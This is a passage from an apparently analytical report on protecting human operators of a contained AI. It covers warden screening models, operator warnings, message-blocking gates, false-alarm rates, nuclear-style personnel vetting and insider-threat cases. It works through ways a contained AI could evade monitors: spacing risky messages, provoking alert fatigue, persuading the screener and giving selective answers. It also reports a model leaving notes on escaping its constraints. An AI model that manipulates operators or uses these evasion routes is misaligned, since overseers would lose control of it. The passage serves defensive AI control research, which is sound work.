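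Wachowiak and colleagues also gave some dishonest advisers a profile of the participant, with scores for five personality traits and a few answers about programming, chatbots and investing. The profile made no significant difference to any decision, but the estimates ranged from 19 points less success to 20 points more. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. The result is weak evidence that a short profile adds little to an AI's power over a stranger. The study did not test what an AI could learn in six months of conversation with the same operator.

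### How weak a warden can be

To try many more combinations, the researchers ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which another language model, the target, took the person's place. The simulations covered 14 scenarios, including one in which a sandboxed AI tried to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access.

The main comparison used 9,408 of these conversations and models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Llama. In each family, the most capable of three models was the adversary and the least capable was the target. The adversary achieved its goal in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. Honest advisers did 14.8 points worse with a warden, a larger drop than with people.

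The weakest wardens were no more capable than the targets they protected, yet they reduced the adversary's success rate to 13.5%. Mid-capability wardens reduced it to 12.8%, and wardens as capable as the adversary reduced it to 10.8%. So the weakest wardens provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit of the strongest.

This is the most encouraging result in the study. It suggests that a warden is useful largely because nobody is asking it for a decision and it has only one thing to look for. A separate test supports this explanation. When the researchers only told the target to be on guard against manipulation, it resisted nearly as well as it did with some wardens, though several others worked better.

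General ability may also be a poor predictor of how well a model would serve as a warden. *Under the Influence* (2026) had language models persuade one another in the puzzle game Sokoban, and found that a model good at the puzzle was not necessarily persuasive or vigilant towards other models' advice, nor was a persuasive model necessarily vigilant. A laboratory should therefore test candidates on manipulative conversations instead of choosing the model with the best scores in mathematics or programming.

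There are three reasons not to rely on the 13.5% figure. The simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, except in the investment scenario. The gap in ability was only that between a company's best and cheapest models, and a laboratory might contain an AI much further ahead of any model it trusts. The adversary's instructions also didn't mention a warden, so it had no particular reason to try to evade one. An AI that knows about a monitor may find ways to get past it.

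### Warning the operator

A warning leaves the operator's exposure unchanged, because she still reads everything the AI writes. It can only change how she reads it.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of warning people about manipulation. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to slip in manipulative messages, such as flattery or a much warmer description of the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. Participants with no protection followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. Others had a cartoon dog that barked and showed a dismissible message when a separate model detected manipulation, and they followed the suggestions 53.7% of the time.

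A third group had to type a reply to each alert before continuing, which the researchers had expected to work best. These participants followed 63.0% of the suggestions, a rate that didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Two more groups read a briefing about manipulative tactics beforehand and got no alerts, and their compliance wasn't significantly lower than that of the group with no protection. Each group had only about 30 people, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that telling operators beforehand what to look out for doesn't replace alerting them at the right moment.

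The alerts worked without making people any better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag messages as manipulative, but 80% never correctly flagged one. Those who received alerts did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. A laboratory therefore can't tell whether its operators are safe by asking them whether they have noticed any manipulation.

An explanation seems to help more than a warning alone. In further simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues compared full notes with a fixed notice that the conversation was risky, and the adversary's success was 23 points lower with the full notes. They haven't yet repeated this comparison with people, so the mere presence of a warden may account for some of the effect on the 120 participants.

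Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested detailed explanations on people. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, an interface labelled the AI's manipulative replies and, on request, highlighted the relevant words and named the aim behind them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than the control group's.

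That figure shows what warnings might achieve if the screener always identified the AI's tactic correctly. The researchers had instructed the AI to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that choice. A laboratory can't count on a contained AI to report its tactics honestly. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. A language model barely agreed with either, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

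The human labellers in the *AI Watchdog* study agreed much better, at 0.78 on the same scale. But the chatbot in that study was told to make plain compliments or to claim memories of the smell of bread, while Smith and colleagues made their AI subtler after people in an early trial saw through it. Any detection rate therefore depends partly on how crude the test messages were.

### Blocking and rewriting

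Blocking a message reduces exposure because the operator never sees it. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents a screening system that blocks messages. Unlike a warden, it is meant to stop people from using an AI assistant to manipulate somebody else, for instance by planning a series of affectionate messages that leads up to a request for money, but its mechanism would also suit a contained AI. One gate checks the user's requests before the assistant answers, and another checks the answers. If either gate detects too much risk, the system sends a fixed refusal and ends the conversation.

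Tan and colleagues tested the gates on 1,000 scripted five-turn conversations, with eight models as the assistant. Half of the scripts came from would-be manipulators and half from possible victims seeking help.

| Protection | Manipulators' conversations in which the assistant gave harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| A general instruction to be safe | 52.9% |
| Gate on requests | 13.0% |
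| Gate on answers | 10.1% |
| Both gates | None observed in 4,000 |

The averages for the single gates don't show that each gate failed badly with one assistant. The gate on answers cut harmful help to below 1% for seven of the eight assistants but had no effect on the eighth, which gave harmful help in 79.4% of conversations without the gate and 79.6% with it. The gate on requests failed almost as completely, but with a different assistant, which is why the two gates did so well together. A laboratory guarding one AI would need to know whether the gate works on that AI, which it can't learn from an average over eight others.

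The harm rates also depend on which model does the grading. In the main results, GPT-4o-mini both operated the gates and judged the final conversations. Two other models regraded the conversations and also found much less harm with the gates. A third found more, probably because it misclassified refusals as harmful help. The experiment involved no live users.

The gate also raises false alarms. For their main results, Tan and colleagues assume that the system has information about who is a manipulator and who is a victim. When they removed that information, the gate wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' conversations with one assistant and 5.2% with another. At those rates, an operator who holds ten short sessions a day would lose an honest one every day or two.

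The operator would soon want a way to see the blocked messages. If she can unblock them herself, the block is little more than a warning, because an operator who has come to trust the AI will override it. A laboratory could leave the decision to someone who doesn't talk to the AI and can see why the warden objected. If the warden only warns, that person could receive a copy of each alert, so that the operator could still overrule the warden, but not unnoticed.

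Rewriting is a compromise in which the screening model restates the AI's answer in its own words. None of these experiments tested it. It should remove flattery, pleas and most hidden signals, but it would do less to limit persuasion through information. The Oxford trials linked the AI's persuasiveness to the number of factual claims it made, and a faithful paraphrase would keep them all. A short summary would drop many of them, but the weaker model would have to choose which, and it might leave out an important qualification. Rewriting is also risky for computer code or a proof, where a small change of wording can introduce an error that the operator will wrongly attribute to the contained AI.

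### One message or the whole conversation

A question about a colleague's working hours may be harmless on its own but worrying after three questions about the night shift. The warden could detect this because it read the whole conversation, whereas the detector in the *AI Watchdog* study assessed one exchange at a time.

HRGuard combines the two approaches. It gives each message a risk score r_t and keeps a running total, c_t, in which older messages gradually count for less:

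c_t = max(0, 0.85 × c_(t−1) + r_t)

The gate closes if a single message scores at least 5, if the total reaches 6, or if the message shows certain severe signs, such as a false identity. Two consecutive messages that each score 4 would close it, because the total would be 0.85 × 4 + 4 = 7.4.

The running total made practically no difference in the tests. The manipulators' messages typically scored around 13 to 15, so a single message was enough to close the gate, usually by the second turn. Five-turn conversations can't show how well the total would catch someone who spreads an attempt over weeks.

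A running total that fades over time would probably fail to stop an AI that spaces out its risky messages. Suppose an AI repeatedly sends one message that scores 4, followed by nine that score 0. The total fades between the risky messages and never rises above 5, so the gate stays open. If the laboratory stopped old scores from fading, the second risky message would close the gate, but so would two ambiguous remarks in an honest conversation that lasted all year.

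A laboratory facing a patient adversary would need to keep the record across sessions and operators. It could have a fresh copy of the screening model score each message and an ordinary program, which can't be persuaded, add up the scores. A person could then review slow rises in the total that don't justify closing the gate.

### Three attempts

Each dishonest adviser in the warden experiment had one conversation with each participant. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test what happens when an adversary returns, so the following calculation, which uses the earlier formula for repeated attempts, is only an illustration.

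If each attempt has a 30.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.304)³ = 1 − 0.696³ ≈ 66%

That is about the same as the 65.4% chance for a single attempt without a warden. On these assumptions, a patient adversary can make up for the warden with two extra conversations.

People may grow warier, however, as quiz takers apparently did after seeing through one of Claude's lies. If each failed attempt made the next one a third less likely to succeed, the chances would be 30.4%, 20.3%, 13.5% and so on. The chance of at least one success would then be 52% after three attempts and would never exceed 64%, however long the adversary continued.

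An operator could also become less wary after dismissing several false alarms, and an AI that fails in one attempt can be useful for days afterwards.

The laboratory's response to an alert could therefore matter more than the 30.4% figure. An adversary may never get a third attempt if an alert can lead to its suspension, but it can keep trying without limit if the alert disappears when the operator closes it.

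### When most alarms are false

Half of the advisers in the warden experiment were dishonest. In a laboratory, manipulative messages might be very rare, and most alerts from even a good screener would then be false alarms.

Let b be the share of messages that are manipulative, h the share of those that the screener flags, and f the share of honest messages that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are false is

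(1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bh)

Suppose the screener catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An operator who reads fifty messages a day reads 10,000 in 200 working days. If one message in 1,000 is manipulative, ten of these will be, and the screener will flag eight of them along with about 500 honest messages. The operator will get two or three false alarms a day and a correct alert about once every five weeks.

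| Manipulative messages | False alerts if the screener wrongly flags 5% of honest messages | False alerts if it wrongly flags 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 86% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% |

A stricter standard for raising an alert reduces false alarms but misses more manipulation. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), detectors that labelled an AI assistant as either manipulative or not almost never accused an honest one, but they missed an average of 73% of the manipulative ones. Giving each assistant a score and flagging those above a low threshold reduced misses to 20%. Even a very low false alarm rate may be too high when manipulation is rare. If a screener wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000 and catches 27% of manipulative ones, the operator in the example would still get about ten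 false alerts and three correct ones.

Wachowiak and colleagues' wardens rated each alert as medium or high risk, and in the simulations they issued more than twice as many high-risk alerts about adversaries as about honest advisers. Medium-risk alerts were more common with honest advisers, by 15 percentage points. The difference in high-risk alerts is useful when half of the advisers are dishonest, but much less useful when few are. If one message in 100 is manipulative and a high-risk alert is three times as likely for a manipulative message as for an honest one, the alert raises the chance of manipulation from 1% to about 3%.

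An operator who investigates hundreds of alerts and finds nothing will start to dismiss them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research showing that people pay less attention to a computer security warning each time they see it, though varying its appearance slows the decline. Smith and colleagues interviewed people while designing their interface. Some expected repeated warnings to be a burden, and most ignored a panel that listed every tactic. If an operator closes half of her alerts unread, she will read warnings about only 40% of manipulative messages, even if the screener catches 80%. None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure this decline in attention, and each participant in the warden study had only four conversations.

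An adversary could deliberately worsen the fatigue by phrasing harmless answers in a slightly pushy way until the operator decides that the warden is oversensitive, and then make its real attempt. The operator would have good evidence for her opinion, because every alert she had checked would have been false.

One remedy is to interrupt the operator only for the most serious alerts and send the rest to a reviewer, who can look for patterns at the end of the day. The laboratory could also plant manipulative messages. If it hid 100 of them among the operator's 10,000 messages, about 85% of her alerts would be false instead of 98%, and the laboratory would learn how many of the planted messages she ignored. It would need to tell her promptly which messages were planted, or she might start to assume that every alert is a drill.

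### What a weaker reader misses

The warden's instructions describe social pressure, which a modest model can recognise in almost any subject. Technical tricks are harder to recognise. If a contained AI says an experiment needs a cable between two computers, the screener has to understand the experiment to judge whether that is true. The simulated scenarios don't test this problem, because a weak model could follow what was at stake in them.

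The screening model may also be persuaded by the messages it screens. Without a warden, the adversaries in the simulations persuaded other language models about a third of the time, with rates from 24.5% to 50% depending on the target's assigned personality. Those adversaries were addressing the target, but a contained AI could write for both the operator and the screener, giving the operator a reassuring reason and the screener a plausible safety justification. If both accept the message, the result is a common-cause failure, and the lack of a warning from the screener may reassure the operator further.

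The hardest message to screen is a true but selective answer. Suppose an operator asks a contained AI to compare three designs for a new computer room. The AI's answer is accurate, but it describes the advantages of the design with the most outside connections fully and those of the other two only briefly. A warden that looks for pressure and false claims has nothing to flag, because the answer contains neither.

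Hiring was the decision most like this one, because a dishonest adviser could make its case by discussing the candidates' real strengths and weaknesses. The warden helped least in hiring, which was also one of the two decisions where it most harmed honest advisers. With so few conversations, the weak result may be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if selective advice and honest advice look alike.

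A laboratory can make selective reporting harder by controlling the form of the AI's answer. The operator could require the same facts about each design, in the same order and at the same length, or ask a freshly reset copy of the AI to argue for each design in turn. The screening model could then check whether any required facts are missing, which is much easier than judging motives. The person who decides which facts to require needs to know the subject well and have no reason to favour the AI's answer.

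## Vetting: the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

Anyone who reads the screening model's alerts, keeps the rota or holds half of a release code could undo the protection, so a laboratory needs to choose these people carefully and notice if they change. The US armed forces have long tried to do this for the people who handle nuclear weapons, through the Personnel Reliability Program.

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) sets out the rules. *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a guide from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, still relies on the manual.

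### From candidate to custodian

The programme covers only people whose jobs give them an opportunity to misuse a weapon. Someone in a "critical" position can help to launch a weapon, controls its codes, or has access to it and knows how to tamper with it undetected. Someone in a "controlled" position has access without that knowledge, or guards the weapon or the entrance to its area. A cook in the same unit who never has access needs no certification. Commanders must keep the number of certified positions to a minimum and review that number every year.

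One person, the certifying official, decides whether each candidate is reliable. He is responsible for the unit's nuclear work and must see his subordinates often enough to keep judging them. A more senior reviewing official has to screen him before he can certify anyone else.

The certifying official starts with a background investigation, normally less than five years old. Candidates must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance for a critical position, or a Secret clearance for a controlled one. The official also reads the candidate's personnel file and conducts an interview, and the candidate is subject to drug testing. Medical staff trained for the programme check the candidate's health records, and a clinician examines the candidate only if the records are inadequate. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, listed a medical examination and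 a standard psychological test for every candidate among the reforms that the armed forces had not adopted, and the current manual still requires neither.

The official makes an "overall common sense judgment" rather than adding up a score, using guidance on personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and misuse of computers. Debt counts against a candidate, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and he is repaying it. Unexplained wealth also counts against him, as does hiding anything that would expose him to blackmail. Some findings disqualify a candidate automatically, including drug trafficking and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks.

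After certification, the official continues to observe each person's work and behaviour, on and off duty. If he can't see someone regularly, he must compensate with measures such as extra interviews, drug tests and credit checks. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and some people who work on nuclear command and control face random polygraph (lie detector) tests. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability.

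An official who doubts someone's reliability can suspend him without starting proceedings to remove him. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. It suits temporary problems, such as stress or a course of medication. Decertification removes someone from the programme and goes on his permanent record. He must receive written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official then examines the case. If the cause disappears, he can apply through his superiors for reinstatement.

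It would be particularly useful for an AI laboratory to adapt the program's provision for victims of sexual assault who choose to report it confidentially. If the assault affects a victim's work, the medical authority can tell the certifying official to suspend her without revealing why. Similarly, an operator who has told a contained AI something embarrassing could ask a counsellor to take her off the rota, and her manager would not need to know what she had said.

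### Removals from 1975 to 1990

Abrams compiled sixteen years of figures from the department's annual reports. The table shows selected years.

| Year | People in the programme | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, commanders decertified people about 66,000 times. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of these removals, and mental, physical or character traits for 20%. Courts martial, serious convictions and contempt for authority made up 16%, poor attitude 15%, alcohol abuse 11% and negligence 8%.

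Abrams attributed the fall in the 1980s mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. Removals for drug abuse dropped sharply, while removals for alcohol abuse rose. These figures are more than 35 years old, so they are a poor guide to today's rates. The manual still requires the armed forces to report removals by cause every February.

Abrams inferred from the 1990 total that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time, but 1,900 is the number commanders removed over a year. If the flow is steady, the number serving at any one time equals the yearly removals multiplied by the average delay, in years, before commanders noticed each person. A delay of three months gives 475 people and three years gives 5,700, not counting anyone commanders never noticed. A laboratory should try above all to shorten this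 delay, because a patient adversary benefits from every extra month with an operator who has begun to give in.

The number of removals is also a poor measure of danger, since a sailor who smoked marijuana counts the same as one who planned to steal a weapon. ORISE's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a profile of a similar programme at the US Department of Energy, at least separates removals over reliability from those for other reasons.

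### Four certified men

Within about a year, four men with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people. All four had passed through the programme. In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. That July, a technician who helped control a submarine's missiles murdered an elderly couple. In August, police arrested a reserve commander who had stabbed two people to death. In January 1990, another missile technician shot dead two crewmates and a shop assistant, then killed himself.

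Two of these cases had plenty of warning signs. The Marine had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. The second technician was known to drink heavily and carry an unregistered handgun, and had claimed to be a trained assassin. The programme depended on colleagues to report each other, but nobody passed this on to the officials who could have removed them, just as the launch officers at Malmstrom didn't report the cheating. The navy reportedly reviewed the first technician's records and found no problem with the screening.

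None of the four is known to have misused a nuclear weapon. But if colleagues can overlook behaviour this alarming, they could easily overlook an operator who has started to speak warmly of the AI.

### Bruce Ivins and the biosecurity board

Anthrax spores sent through the US mail killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

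A panel of behavioural experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of serious psychological problems. It concluded that if the army had looked into his medical records, it would have found enough to disqualify him from working with anthrax. On this account, the usual checks would have worked if they had been done properly.

The US government's biosecurity advisory board had been more sceptical when it considered whether everyone working with the most dangerous pathogens should join a national reliability programme. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), advised against one. The board found "very little evidence" that many of the extra assessments in such programmes could identify people who posed an insider threat. These programmes may include psychological evaluations, polygraph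 tests and credit checks.

The board also feared that a burdensome programme might drive talented young scientists into other fields and some research abroad. Those who remained could become isolated from other scientists, which might even increase the risk of an insider attack. Many of the people the board consulted thought a culture of responsibility was the best defence.

One of the board's arguments is weak. Researchers who wanted access to these pathogens already had to pass a federal check for criminal history and possible terrorist ties. The board took the very low number of unfavourable results as a sign that institutions were screening people well before submitting their names. But a check that missed most dangerous people would also produce few unfavourable results.

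The panel and the board could both be right. Ivins's records might well have disqualified him, but many harmless people have similar records. According to Abrams, about 95,000 people in the US Army had psychiatric disorders during the 1980s. A rule strict enough to exclude the one person who would mail anthrax would also exclude a great many harmless people. A country might reasonably refuse to apply such a rule to a whole field of research, while a laboratory filling ten jobs might accept it.

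It is also very hard to show that a programme prevents rare crimes. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would commit a serious act of sabotage. The nuclear programme of 1990 would then have included about seven such people. If it stopped half of them, it would have prevented three or four crimes, but there would be no comparison group to show this.

An AI laboratory resembles both a nuclear weapons site and a pathogen laboratory. Its researchers, like pathogen researchers, have other career options and are used to working openly with foreign colleagues. The board considered pathogens unsuited to nuclear-style security partly because they occur in nature and can multiply from a tiny sample. An AI laboratory, however, can track the machines that run a contained AI and the people who talk to it, and impose the strictest checks only on those people.

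### Trusted people who betrayed their employers

A good record at hiring is weak protection. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observed that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had passed screening. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collected examples from nuclear sites, armies, banks and bodyguard units. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear plant before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

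Bunn and Sagan warn managers against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Groups that see themselves as a carefully chosen elite are especially likely to make this mistake, because they praise their members' loyalty to keep up morale and then come to believe the praise. They are also prone to a halo effect, where members trust a colleague because they like him. One of the two bodyguards who assassinated the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 was her personal favourite.

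Reliable people can also be coerced. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The vault required two managers to open it, but the thieves got around this two-person rule by threatening both. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. A contained AI could make a similar threat by claiming to have accomplices outside who would carry it out. Operators therefore need a way to report a threat immediately, even one that sounds absurd.

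Organisations can also ignore obvious warnings. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had openly defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors. According to Bunn and Sagan, removing him would have been slow and cumbersome, and the army needed psychiatrists. Each post kept its own detailed files on officers, and the army destroyed them when an officer moved on. The evaluations that followed Hasan were all positive.

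A laboratory could easily repeat these mistakes. Few people may understand the AI well enough to work with it, so a manager will hesitate to suspend one of them over a vague worry. Rotating operators adds the risk that each new manager starts with no record of earlier concerns. Managers should pass on concerns about an operator when she moves to a new post, and she should have a chance to answer them.

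The certifying official needs to know the operators well, which makes the team's own manager the natural choice, but that manager has a conflict of interest because he gets credit for the AI's output. A laboratory could let the manager suspend people but leave reinstatement to someone outside the project who never talks to the AI.

### What the removals leave out

Removal figures may miss much of what vetting achieves, because they don't count people who stay away or change their behaviour. A heavy drug user may never apply for a nuclear post. Someone who already holds a post may give up drugs, or see a doctor about his drinking while he can still keep his job.

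Abrams's data give this argument some support. Early surveys found drug use about as common in the armed forces as among civilians. By 1985, after the armed forces had introduced widespread urine tests, 13.7% of military personnel aged 18 to 25 had used drugs in the past 30 days, compared with 29% of civilians of the same age. Removals from the nuclear programme for drug abuse fell as well. Anyone judging the programme by its removals would have thought it was becoming less effective while drug use was falling. Drug testing across the armed forces, rather than the nuclear programme, probably caused much of the fall in drug use.

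Urine tests deterred drug use in the armed forces because everyone knew the tests could detect it. The armed forces had less success with alcohol. Average consumption fell, but dependence stayed roughly constant. Nobody has a test for whether an operator has begun to trust the AI too much, so vetting would probably deter this less than it deterred drug use.

Vetting can also lead people to hide problems. If an operator expects to lose her job for admitting that she did the AI a small favour, she will say nothing, and the AI can then use her silence against her. The manual partly allows for this by letting officials take a lenient view of someone who corrects a false statement before anyone confronts him, or who promptly tries to put right a misuse of a computer system. A laboratory could go further and promise that nobody will lose their job over a minor breach they report within a day. With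 that promise, Joyce Mitchell might still have kept quiet about Matt's kiss, but she would have had less to lose by reporting it.

Prompt decisions also help, because a worried colleague is more likely to speak up if the result will be a short suspension rather than a long inquiry. The Department of the Air Force's version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, is meant to let certifying officials decide more efficiently.

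### One hundred candidates

Even fairly good screening could reject more sound candidates than vulnerable ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5 of 100 candidates are vulnerable to manipulation, and that screening catches 60% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the other 95. On average, it would reject 3 vulnerable candidates and 9.5 sound ones, so about three-quarters of those rejected would have been good operators.

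The remaining pool contains 2 vulnerable candidates and 85.5 sound ones, so 2.3% of it is vulnerable. If a laboratory picks ten operators at random from a large pool like this, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^10 ≈ 21%

Without screening, the risk for ten operators would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so screening roughly halves it. A laboratory could also use screening to employ a larger team, since 22 screened operators carry about the same risk as ten unscreened ones.

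The result depends on whether the screening looks for the right weakness.

| Vulnerable candidates rejected | Other candidates rejected | Vulnerable share of those accepted | Chance that a team of ten includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 42% |

In the third row, the laboratory screens for traits unrelated to the danger, so it rejects a tenth of its candidates without any benefit. In the last row, the vulnerable candidates make a slightly better impression than the others, so screening makes the team a little worse.

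People can also become vulnerable after they are hired. Suppose the laboratory chose ten operators with no vulnerabilities, but each had a 1% chance per year of becoming vulnerable, perhaps through a bereavement or a divorce. Over the five years between background investigations, the chance that at least one of them becomes vulnerable is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. That is as high as the risk with no initial screening, so continuing evaluation matters at least as much as careful hiring.

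### The conscientious operator

The nuclear programme mainly screens out people who are unstable, in debt, open to blackmail, disloyal or careless about rules. This makes sense against a foreign intelligence service. It would also help against an AI that uses an operator's small breaches as leverage, as prisoners use favours from guards.

But an AI may appeal to an operator's conscience. It could claim that it is suffering, or that people will die unless she lets it out to cure a disease. An operator who takes her moral obligations seriously might find this harder to dismiss than one who cares only about her salary. Blake Lemoine wanted to protect LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. The manual requires "personal integrity" and emotional stability, but an honest and stable person can still act on a false belief.

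Conscientious people are more likely to follow the rules, read the logs properly and report their own mistakes, so laboratories should not avoid them. It is not known whether conscientiousness makes an operator safer or more vulnerable overall, and the answer may depend on how much the AI knows about her.

There is little evidence on which traits would make someone susceptible. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on about 35 years of research, says that even ordinary insider threats are still poorly understood in significant ways. The companion-chatbot trial provides tentative evidence that people with a strong desire for connection are easier to influence. The warden experiment tested whether an AI could exploit participants' personality scores, but it didn't test whether those scores predicted who would give in.

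The nuclear programme does screen for one belief, a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A laboratory could ask its candidates what they would do if they became convinced that the AI was conscious and that confining it was wrong. A candidate who insists that she could never believe this may lack imagination. A better answer is that she would end the session and take the question to somebody outside the team. The laboratory would have to appoint such a person and take the question seriously, because otherwise an operator with a real moral worry could only suppress it or act alone.

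A laboratory could also test candidates directly by having them work with an AI instructed to seek small favours. This would measure their behaviour instead of inferring it from their personality, but a short test would miss many susceptible people. A candidate who gives in to 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of resisting 20 in a row, if the attempts are independent. Candidates who suspected a test would also be more cautious, and the test AI might be much less persuasive than the one they would later face.

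### A recorder at OpenAI

A recent case at an AI company involves a more traditional threat. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the company found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

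The engineer had joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. No court has convicted him, and he is presumed innocent. Nobody has suggested that an AI persuaded him to plant a recording device.

If the allegations are true, warning signs appeared before anyone found the recorder. Prosecutors say cameras showed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. They also say he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives worked. Each of these has an innocent explanation, and a background check in 2025 couldn't have revealed any of them. Continuing evaluation might have, if someone had looked at the door camera footage and the queries together.

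OpenAI said that its own models helped it understand the device and identify the employee. This is a sensible use of AI, but a laboratory shouldn't let a contained AI, or another copy of the same model, help investigate its operators. A vetting file may describe someone's debts, illnesses, marriage and past mistakes, which are details a manipulator would want. The laboratory should keep these files on separate systems that the AI can't read, and nobody should paste an extract into a conversation with it.

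## Using the procedures together, and what AI laboratories do now

If a laboratory adopted all five procedures, some would interfere with others. Nobody has tried the full set on a contained AI, so we have to infer the conflicts from how each procedure works.

### Where the procedures conflict

Two-person work doubles the number of people who read the AI's messages. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of winning over each operator in a year, independently. Requiring two operators for an act, instead of one, cuts the risk that the AI can get it done from 5% to 0.25%. But the chance that the AI has at least one helper rises from 5% to 9.75%, and one helper is enough to memorise a program or take a printed page outside.

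Rotation requires even more people. Replacing a pair every three months takes eight people a year. Suppose 30 employees understand the system well enough to supervise it, but the laboratory excludes the six who built the container and vetting rejects four of the others. The remaining 20 would last two and a half years if nobody served twice. After that, the laboratory would have to bring people back, relax the vetting or hire in a hurry, as some American nuclear plants apparently did when they added guards after 2001.

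Frequent moves also make continuing evaluation harder. The nuclear reliability programme depends on an official who sees staff often enough to notice changes in them. A manager who has known an operator for six weeks can't tell whether she is unusually withdrawn or has always been quiet. Somebody outside the project would have to keep track of each operator from post to post.

A limit on turns can make the AI's messages longer. An operator with only five turns will ask for everything at once and get five long answers. In the Oxford trials, the AI's advantage over expert debaters came from how much it wrote, so those five answers might influence her more than fifteen short ones. The limit should cover words as well as turns. Any time limit should pause while she waits for a colleague's approval, because otherwise both of them would feel pressure to hurry.

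A screening model can make two operators less attentive. Suppose the model misses 20% of manipulative messages, and an operator who reads carefully misses 70% of those. If two operators read carefully and independently, 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10%, of manipulative messages get past everyone. If both stop looking for manipulation when there is no alert, 20% get through. Frequent alerts encourage this, because operators come to rely on the model to spot manipulation. One remedy is to have each operator record whether she thinks a message is manipulative before she sees whether the model flagged it.

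Resetting the AI's memory makes slow manipulation harder for the AI to carry out, but also harder for a reviewer to detect. If the AI keeps its memory for six months, the reviewer can follow a single thread from a compliment to a small favour to a larger one. With daily resets, the reviewer has more than a hundred separate conversations to compare, each of which starts politely. A screening model that the laboratory also resets has access to only one of them.

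Resets can fail completely if the AI finds somewhere to leave a message. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* cited a Reuters report that a model used inside OpenAI had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. That model wasn't contained in the sense used here, but an operator who pastes a summary of yesterday's session into today's gives a contained AI a similar opportunity.

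Always resetting the AI also limits the laboratory's research. The laboratory never learns how the AI behaves with months of memory, which it would want to know before letting anyone use the AI that way.

### Combinations that work

Rotating operators works best when the AI is also reset, because the AI then has to start again with a stranger. But a new operator won't recognise a request that the AI has made before, so the log needs a permanent reader who never talks to the AI. A long-serving reader is less of a risk than a long-serving operator because the AI can't converse with her, though it might guess that someone reads the log and write with that person in mind.

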